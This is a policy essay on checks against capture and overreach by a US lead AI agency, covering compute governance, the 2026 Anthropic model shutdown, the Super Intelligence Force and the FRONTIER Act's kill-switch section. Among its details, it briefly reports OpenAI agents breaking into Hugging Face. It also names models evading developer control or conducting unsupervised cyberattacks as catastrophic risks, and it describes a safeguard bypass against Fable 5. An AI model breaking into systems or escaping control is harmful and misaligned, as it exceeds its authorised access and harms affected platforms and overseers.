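# Checks and balances on a lead agency for AI and computing power

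## What a lead AI agency does and how it can go wrong

A lead agency for artificial intelligence (AI) is the public body with the main authority to coordinate AI development, or to oversee AI models and the computing power behind them. One government may set it up, or several may do so together. Proposals for such an agency mostly concern frontier models, which are models at or near the limit of current capability. Several US bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. The proposals also concern compute, meaning the advanced chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI.

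Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, saw serious drawbacks in a single US agency for all of AI, and no prospect of one in the short or medium term. Two years later, President Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies and the public, according to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Congress had still not passed a law that broadly regulates AI, so the United States is acquiring something like a lead agency before it has a statute setting that agency's limits.

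Suppose a developer called Halden has been selling access to a model named Corvus for three weeks. An outside tester sends the lead agency prompts that get Corvus to write working code for attacking the controllers in water-treatment plants. The agency orders Halden to withdraw the model everywhere within 24 hours.

### The powers an agency may hold

Testing before release is the mildest power. Agency staff get a model before the public does and measure what it can do. In the United States, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this work. Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes evaluations under voluntary agreements, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) added a voluntary scheme under which developers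 may give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. Under licensing, the developer may not release a model until the agency has tested and approved it. An emergency order, such as the Corvus order, applies to a model already in use and is useful only if the agency can issue it quickly.

An agency may also have several powers over hardware. It may decide who can buy advanced chips abroad. In 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to case-by-case review of licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*). An agency may also keep a register of large computing clusters, so that it knows who could train a frontier model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways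 to build one: an international registry of AI chips, and compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers on large training runs.

The agency can go further and allocate compute, lending chips from a government stock to universities, start-ups or defensive research. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) suggest in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a government with a large enough reserve could speed up or slow down AI progress as a whole by varying how much compute reaches the economy. Finally, the agency may run a development project itself, perhaps jointly with other states. It then supervises its own work unless someone else has authority over the project.

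US agencies exercise powers like these through a few legal forms, which Sharma and Rozenshtein describe. Congress passes an "organic statute" that creates the agency's authority and sets its limits. Within those limits, the agency makes general rules, usually by publishing a draft and answering public comments. It also decides individual cases, investigates with subpoenas and audits, and enforces with fines and lawsuits. In the Corvus case, the agency would investigate by demanding Halden's test logs, and the withdrawal order would be a decision in an individual case. If the agency had already published a general rule setting a threshold for dangerous cyber capability, Halden could have tested against that threshold, and anyone reviewing the order later could use it to judge the order.

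### Why regulators reach for compute

Data, algorithms and finished models are all information, which people can copy at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them appealing to regulators.

- Compute is detectable. A frontier training cluster in 2024 needed tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much power as tens of thousands of US homes, in buildings the size of several football fields.
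- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can cut off another user, if need be by pulling out the network cable.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, and a law can name a number of operations above which duties begin.
- Few firms make it. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for leading-edge chips in 2020, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

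Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four. Data, algorithms and trained models score low on detectability. Because trained models are hard to detect, Sastry and colleagues want regulators to look at development as well as use. A frontier model is hardest to hide during training. Once it is finished, a single copy runs on a small number of chips, and a thief who has stolen its weights (the numbers that make it work) will not report to anyone.

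The method has limits. Satellite images can show a building but reveal little about which model runs inside it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Algorithms also improve every year, which lowers the compute needed for any given ability. The most capable models should stay visible as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. But an agency that wants to keep controlling a *particular* ability has to lower its threshold over time, and each reduction brings a larger number of ordinary firms and researchers under its watch.

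The features that make compute easy to govern also give power to the agency that governs it. Halden rents its chips from a cloud provider, so the agency can shut down Corvus and everything else the company does by ordering the provider to cut Halden off, without Halden's cooperation. Halden has few other providers to turn to. A register of clusters also gathers commercial secrets in one office, which makes that office a target for spies and competitors. Sastry and colleagues observe that control over computation is fairly widely distributed today, though the supply of chips is not, and that central authority over large concentrations of compute would make control less distributed. They expect powerful companies to try to use that authority for their own ends, and they point to the historical record of centralised power, including the suppression of dissent. Heim and colleagues add that officials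 would have more opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour.

### Capture and overreach

Capture means that an agency comes to serve the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. Overreach means that an agency, or the politicians who direct it, uses its powers beyond what the law allows or for purposes the law did not intend. Sharma and Rozenshtein use "overreach" more loosely, to mean burdensome rules that stifle innovation. Such a rule may be unwise but still lawful, and the remedy is to write a better one, whereas an unlawful order has to be stopped by someone with the power to do so.

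The Corvus case could show either capture or overreach. It would be capture if the tester had found the same flaw in a much larger company's model and the agency had responded with six months of friendly consultation because its senior staff hoped to work there. Withdrawing Corvus because Halden's founder had attacked the president on television would be overreach. Both may be present at once, since an order against Halden also benefits its competitors.

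Protecting the agency against either political misuse or industry capture can weaken its protection against the other. Fixed terms and security from dismissal would keep a president from using the agency against Halden's founder, but the agency would still need model access, technical information and engineers, all of which the companies have. CAISI is one example of this reliance on industry. NIST calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and its tests depend on agreements that developers are free to refuse. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. None of this proves capture, but an agency in this position needs the goodwill of the companies it tests, even if it is independent of politicians.

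Closer political control could reduce industry's influence over an agency, but it could also politicise the agency's decisions. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had become CAISSI's informal superior. Some observers expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, which would make it less dependent on industry. Critics feared politicised decisions about cyber and biological risks, and also feared that the centre would mute its findings to please the technology companies. If the second fear is right, political control can itself lead to industry capture. Executive Order 14409 drew both complaints. Officials cut the early-access period from 90 days in the draft to 30 after industry figures and presidential advisers lobbied against it, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive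 order*. A Cato Institute analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* warned that officials could use the order's provisions against companies in conflict with the administration.

### Where someone could step in

A check is a power held by someone outside the agency to block, delay, review, expose or undo what it does. Some checks apply before the agency decides, some while its order is taking effect, and some only afterwards. They also differ in strength. A veto stops a decision, while a delay only allows time to contest it. Review forces the agency to justify itself to someone who may be able to reverse the decision, and disclosure only tells other people what happened. Heim and colleagues list safeguards that vary in both timing and strength. Public comment on draft rules comes early and works mainly by delay,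 judicial review comes late and can undo a decision, and public reports come late and only disclose. Their list also includes inspectors general and consumer advocates, who sit inside the regulator and so count as checks only if the agency's head cannot silence them.

The earliest chance to stop the Corvus order comes before it goes out, if the law requires a rival agency, such as a cyber-defence agency, to agree. To use this veto well, the rival agency would need the tester's prompts, proof that the attack code works on real equipment, a comparison with other public models, and information on which defenders rely on Corvus. The comparison matters because withdrawing Corvus achieves little if three competitors can do the same thing. Sastry and colleagues discuss vetoes over large training runs and raise two worries that also apply here. The details a veto-holder needs are often commercially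 or personally sensitive, so someone must decide narrowly what to share. Every party with a veto also gains great power, including the power to block useful things.

Once the order arrives, Halden has 24 hours, and its lawyers will ask a judge to suspend it. The judge needs the text of the order, the statute behind it, the evidence the agency had when it acted, and an estimate of how much a week's delay would harm each side. An agency can make the decision hard by disclosing little. When a US Commerce Department letter led the developer Anthropic to pull two models in June 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal theory plausible, but the government had not published its legal basis and the two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. A judge in that position can either trust the agency or risk public safety, and most would find it easier to trust the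 agency.

Budget authorities and legislatures act more slowly, and neither is likely to bring Corvus back within the week. A budget committee can attach conditions to next year's money, but it first needs to know how many orders the agency has issued, against whom, and how they turned out. Sharma and Rozenshtein note that many agencies are already short of funds and lose experts to better-paid private jobs, so cutting the budget to punish overreach may make the agency depend more on the companies for expertise. The legislature can summon the agency's head or rewrite the statute. It needs to see a pattern across cases more than the facts of one, and it may need access to secret evidence.

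Outside parties have the least formal power but may be the quickest to act. The original tester can publish, rival laboratories can try to reproduce the result, an employee can go to the press, and a foreign government whose hospitals use Corvus can complain. But they must first know that the order exists and what rule it applied. That was an obstacle in the United States in 2026. The White House completed its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. By mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered.

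Disclosure is therefore the weakest check on its own, but all the others rely on it. The rival agency, the judge, the budget committee and the tester each need facts from the agency's files. Disclosure matters even more when the agency does nothing. If the agency reads the tester's report, takes a call from Halden and closes the file, the rival agency has nothing to veto and the judge has no order to suspend. Most checks respond to an action, but capture often takes the form of inaction. An outsider who learns of the closed file may be the only person able to start any of the other checks.

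### Who held these powers in late 2026

No single body in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China held all of these powers. In the United States, they were spread across several offices, the newest of which, the Super Intelligence Force, had a mandate to coordinate and recommend. Cybernews reported in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* that the Force would have 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the proper federal role. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes divided enforcement in the EU and reliance on existing sector regulators in Britain. China regulates public chatbots and similar services mainly through interim measures on generative AI from 2023.

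| Jurisdiction | Body | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI | Tests models by voluntary agreement | NIST |
| United States | Director of the National Security Agency | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models" for voluntary early access | Federal Register |
| United States | Bureau of Industry and Security | Licenses exports of advanced AI chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
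| United States | Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy; answers to the president and chief of staff | Cybernews |
| European Union | AI Office, European Commission and national authorities | Share enforcement of the AI Act | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| United Kingdom | Sector regulators | Apply existing powers to AI in their own fields | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Receives security assessments and filings for public generative AI services | Interim measures of 2023 |

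## The case for an agency under presidential direction, and its first test in 2026

One way to constrain a lead agency is to put it directly under an elected president, who can overrule it the same day and answers to voters for what it does. The United States moved towards this arrangement in 2026. Officials have defended it mostly in orders and short remarks to the press, but the argument behind those remarks is strong.

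### Why a president might do the job better

A US agency needs at least several months to make a rule through public comment. A developer can release a new model to millions of people in an afternoon, and by the time a rule about one dangerous ability takes effect, the next models may have another. A president can order a review this month, change its terms the next, and press a company to withdraw a model overnight. Even a voluntary review offers some of this advantage in speed. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, agencies get time to test a model for offensive and defensive cyber uses before its public release, and may find weaknesses sooner.

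Much of the evidence is also secret. Intelligence officers are best placed to judge whether a model's attack code would work, and a published test would show foreign spies which attacks those officers fear most. It might also help a developer train a model to score just under the threshold. An agency that had to justify every decision in public would need to reveal this material or decide without it.

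Presidential direction also gives voters someone to hold responsible, whereas they cannot dismiss the members of an independent commission that makes a bad decision. AI policy involves the Treasury, the Pentagon, Commerce and Homeland Security, and only the president can settle disputes among them. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who leads the new Super Intelligence Force, sees the main choice as a strategic one. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), adding that being first would make the other risks easier to address. If he is right, somebody has to weigh the danger of a model against the danger of a rival country getting there sooner, and an elected politician has a better claim to make that choice than a technical regulator.

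The last argument in the case is that companies would find it harder to capture a loose group of officials from several departments than a permanent regulator. A permanent regulator keeps the same officials in the same offices for years, and many of them hope for a job in the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that various administration officials, rather than a single office, would review models under the new US framework. A company that won over one of them would still have to persuade the others.

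These arguments differ a good deal in strength. The argument about speed is sound, but it supports a fast emergency power, which a statute could give to almost any official, so it favours presidential control mainly until Congress passes one. The argument about accountability depends on voters knowing what the president decided, which secrecy prevents. The Constitution also bars Donald Trump from being elected again, so voters could punish only his party.

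The argument about capture is the weakest. Without an agency, companies can still lobby the people around the president. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the venture capitalist David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor as "AI czar", both advise Trump on AI, according to Khaleej Times. Industry lobbying had already shortened the early-access period. An informal arrangement gives companies fewer ways to lobby, and those are open mostly to the largest.

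### One national project

Some people would go further and have the government build the most advanced AI itself, or bring the leading developers into a single project it directs. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The case for a single project under presidential direction is that it would reduce both the pressure to race and the risk of theft. Companies racing each other have a reason to release a model before they finish testing it, because they may lose their lead if they delay by a month. A single project has no domestic rival, so it can stop for a month when a test goes badly. It also has one set of model weights to guard, where the country now has several, and it can call on the intelligence agencies for help. If the project is ahead of every foreign competitor, it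 can use part of that lead to work on safety.

But centralisation removes some checks that depend on having several developers. When one company's model shows an alarming ability, outsiders can run the same test on another company's model to see whether the ability is new. Engineers who object to their employer's work can leave for a competitor. With a single project, outsiders could not make that comparison, and the president would direct both the builders and the people who judge their work.

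A project of this kind would therefore need safeguards built into its daily operation, because nobody could count on a regulator being set up later. The testers should report to someone other than the project's director, preferably someone the president cannot dismiss at will. Large training runs and new uses of a model could require the consent of several parties, the veto that Sastry and colleagues discuss. Staff could log who gave the model which instructions, in a form that a leader could not quietly erase, and legislators with security clearances could read the logs. The logs matter because a small group with sole use of a very capable model might need the cooperation of far fewer officials to abuse power than such groups have needed before. But a president who can order the project to begin can probably also order it to drop all these safeguards, unless a statute forbids it.

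### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

Nobody has tried the national project, but a trial of presidential direction of private developers began on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, a developer asks the government whether a model in progress counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

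The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no date for public release, does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access, and does not define a trusted partner. But under one clause, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lawyers took this at face value. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, written on the day Trump signed the order, told clients that the government had no veto and that developers kept control over release dates.

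The clause covers only what its own section authorises, and a later section preserves every power departments already hold by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

Anthropic had released two models on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructed what followed. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a way its researchers had found around the safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company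 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal letter came at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. Commerce sends such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one covered every foreign national worldwide, including Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody.

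Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds, which were a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that risk ending up with foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

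The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor software flaws, all of them already known and ones that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the research. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

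Anthropic later published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to produce one working demonstration of an attack, and every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the technique gave attackers little they did not already have. But it comes from the company with the most to gain from the finding, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary. Officials may have known of something worse, or they may have acted hastily on a report they had not had time to understand.

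### How the models came back

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while the general public waited for Fable 5. This order makes sense if the aim is to give defenders a head start, but it also means that officials were now deciding which organisations could use the best tool available.

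Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre since renamed CAISSI, had examined the safeguards. Lutnick announced that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported.

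Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to place its own technical staff beside the government's evaluators, and to supply "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Better access should improve the tests, but the government now relies more on a developer it had overruled at the start of the episode. The testing centre was already short of money, and it may now be evaluating Anthropic's models partly on computing power that Anthropic provides.

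While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. The limited release began on June 26 with 20 partners. Quartz (2026), citing a staff memo by chief executive Sam Altman, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default.

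CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported on July 8 that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and said release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

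Lutnick had used the word "approve" one week earlier. In June an administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse, but it had just watched a competitor's main product disappear within nine hours of a phone call. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios. De facto licensing is a fair description for models at this level, because companies needed approval in practice although no law required it.

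### The unpublished framework

The order had set an August 1 deadline for a voluntary framework, and the White House announced that it had met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the benchmark and the thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The White House chose not to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft, and industry had sent back edits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that officials showed companies the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were working largely from memory.

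Some of the contents reached the press. Developers would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Companies had no process for reporting incidents publicly, a gap that became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It was not clear which organisations would qualify as trusted partners, or whether any foreign government could.

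Secrecy hurt small developers most. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), and a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for the framework's text, the list of participating companies and the legal basis, according to its own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

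### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, a few days after technology executives signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Clayton leads the Force, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest US venture-capital firms, and that Michael was Uber's chief business officer. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry. Past jobs do not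 prove capture, but they weaken the claim that industry has nobody to approach in a group like this.

The Force has a broad brief but, so far, little formal power. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it is to coordinate policy and examine how companies and agencies report AI breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with the authority it already has. Its 120-day report is due about February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement.

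On December 3 members of the Force met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to set deadlines for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its own external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter other systems in unexpected ways. By January 31 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The companies would have their own arrangements in place a day or so before the government reports on what its role should be. The published milestones include no penalty for missing them and no duty to disclose what the auditor finds.

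### Objections and replies

Most critics accept that the government should examine dangerous models before release. De Mooy (2026) concedes this at the start of *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. De Mooy complains that outsiders cannot tell what makes a model "covered", how long a review may last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, or what the public will learn.

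The administration can argue that its tests have to stay secret, but it could still publish the rules for its reviews. De Mooy points out that for decades the government published the key lengths at which encryption products needed an export licence, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. Publishing a time limit, a list of possible outcomes or a right of appeal would not reveal how to attack a power station. De Mooy would have a model go ahead automatically when the review period expires, unless officials name a legal power to hold it back and give their reasons. A president could adopt all of this without waiting for Congress or losing any speed. Mayer Brown likewise suggests that Commerce could publish a control that applies to every developer once the department knows which technical features concern it.

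The charge of favouritism is harder to settle. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two sides were still fighting over it in court, so observers wondered whether the June letter was further punishment. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that, without rules, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank does not claim that either has happened. It also concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate", and that another administration might have done the same.

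The treatment of OpenAI gives some support to the administration. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the letter to Anthropic, giving the same reason, that the model had reached the level of Mythos. A government interested only in hurting Anthropic had no need to delay Anthropic's main competitor. But OpenAI got a request before launch and a staged release, whereas Anthropic lost products already in use. The difference may have been a matter of timing, since officials heard about the bypass only after Fable 5 was public, or OpenAI's better relations with the White House may have helped. Without a published standard to measure the two decisions against, even an honest administration cannot show that it didn't single out Anthropic.

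The phrase "trusted partners" is central to the objection in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. Heath argues that the Trump administration governs by controlling chokepoints, the places through which money, goods or information must pass, and uses them to reward allies and punish enemies. On this account, a voluntary scheme can give the White House influence over an industry without a statute. It can also let the leading companies help write the rules, borrow the government's authority, and keep the newest models within a group that smaller competitors struggle to join. Heath notes that one law firm was already urging clients to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of selection.

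Events have supported part of this. Large companies saw the draft framework and small ones did not, and by August, according to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had early access under unpublished criteria. But the leading developers have been less content than Heath's account suggests. The government shut down one company's best models, and OpenAI, the other company it restricted, said publicly that the process should not last. Both companies may still prefer this system to a statute with fines, but their June statements do not show that.

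People also disagree about which part of the government should hold the power. Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants oversight in "a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Defenders of the present arrangement would answer that the NSA has the expertise in cyber attack. Both points can be true, since the NSA could run the tests and a civilian office could make and explain the decision. The administration had moved the other way. Days after Trump signed the June order, it reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

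The table covers the period from June 11, when Amazon called, to July 1, when Fable 5 returned.

| Check | Did it operate? | What happened | What is unknown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of another agency | Unknown | Several senior officials took calls from companies | Whether any department objected or could have refused | Axios |
| Notice and reasons for the company | Barely | 90 minutes' warning by telephone, then a letter without specifics | What officials told Anthropic in the morning talks | Axios; Anthropic |
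| Technical review | Late | CAISI, part of the same department, tested the old and new safeguards | Whether CAISI saw Amazon's report before the letter went out | Anthropic |
| Courts | Did not end the order | A customer sued; Commerce lifted the controls itself | Whether the lawsuit affected the timing | Mayer Brown |
| Congress | No sign of it | Critics were still calling for hearings in August | What officials told legislators in private | Center for American Progress |
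| Publicity | Yes | Anthropic disputed the order the same day, and an outside expert criticised it | How far this influenced the reversal | Axios; Anthropic |
| Disclosure by the government | No | Commerce did not publish the letter or its reasons | Whether officials had evidence beyond Amazon's report | Just Security |

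## The case for powers written by Congress and reviewed by judges

Members of Congress from both parties agree that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model. Many also argue that only a statute can both grant and limit that power. In June, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office.

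Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous whoever uses it. Because the June letter barred only foreign nationals, a developer that could verify citizenship could have kept selling the same model to any American, including a criminal, but not to a hospital in an allied country. A statute written for such models could define the danger and apply wherever the user lives.

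The argument also concerns limits, because a president who adopts good procedures voluntarily can drop them just as easily. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks under an executive order rather than a statute. In January 2025 its parent department dissolved it by memo, halfway through an inquiry into the Salt Typhoon breach of telecom networks. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress wrote into law, has lasted through sixty years of administrations.

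### From a discussion draft to a bill

The fullest attempt at such a statute began on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a plan to put the testing centre CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have faced outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). For three years, states could not have passed new laws on how companies build models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this ban.

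Seven weeks later, the two sponsors introduced a shorter bill with a narrower limit on the states and a new power to stop a model. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tier below.

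- A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies.
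- A very large frontier developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It must hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor that judges whether the framework is good enough. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in this tier.

### How section 8 works

Section 8 contains the power to stop a model, and it covers all three tiers. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in one incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving publicly unavailable help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by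 carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires a preliminary determination but no technical assessment. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, or explain in writing why the danger leaves no time for these steps. The bill sets no minimum notice period. The order takes effect on delivery. It must describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity", give its preliminary basis, state the conditions for lifting it, and describe any fix that would remove the risk.

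A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary may not issue another against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then hold one and decide within 30 days, hand over all the information behind the order, and bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The hearing still takes place inside the department, before an officer whom the Secretary may choose.

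To keep the restrictions in place for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is in force. The final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk that states the facts and main reasons. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must apply them and attach the results. A final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that date.

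At every stage the Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed. A developer that thinks this has happened can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer in writing within 14 days.

Judges become involved late in the process. The federal district court in Washington hears all challenges and must set a timetable within 10 days. It can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, the usual test under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies act. But no court may review a provisional order until a final order has replaced it, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. A Secretary who lets a provisional order run for 45 days and then drops it may never have to defend its factual basis to a judge. Another clause lets developers sue over action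 that is not "in accordance with this section". Their lawyers would surely try to use it, but a court would have to reconcile it with the plain bar on reviewing provisional orders.

Four congressional committees get a copy of every order within three days, and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions, but need not publish provisional orders. The public might therefore never learn of a provisional order that lapses unless the developer or a legislator talks about it.

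### The June order under section 8

If section 8 had been law on June 12 and Commerce had sent Anthropic a provisional order instead of an export-control letter, these dates would have applied.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 15 | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to Congress |
| June 22 | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing |
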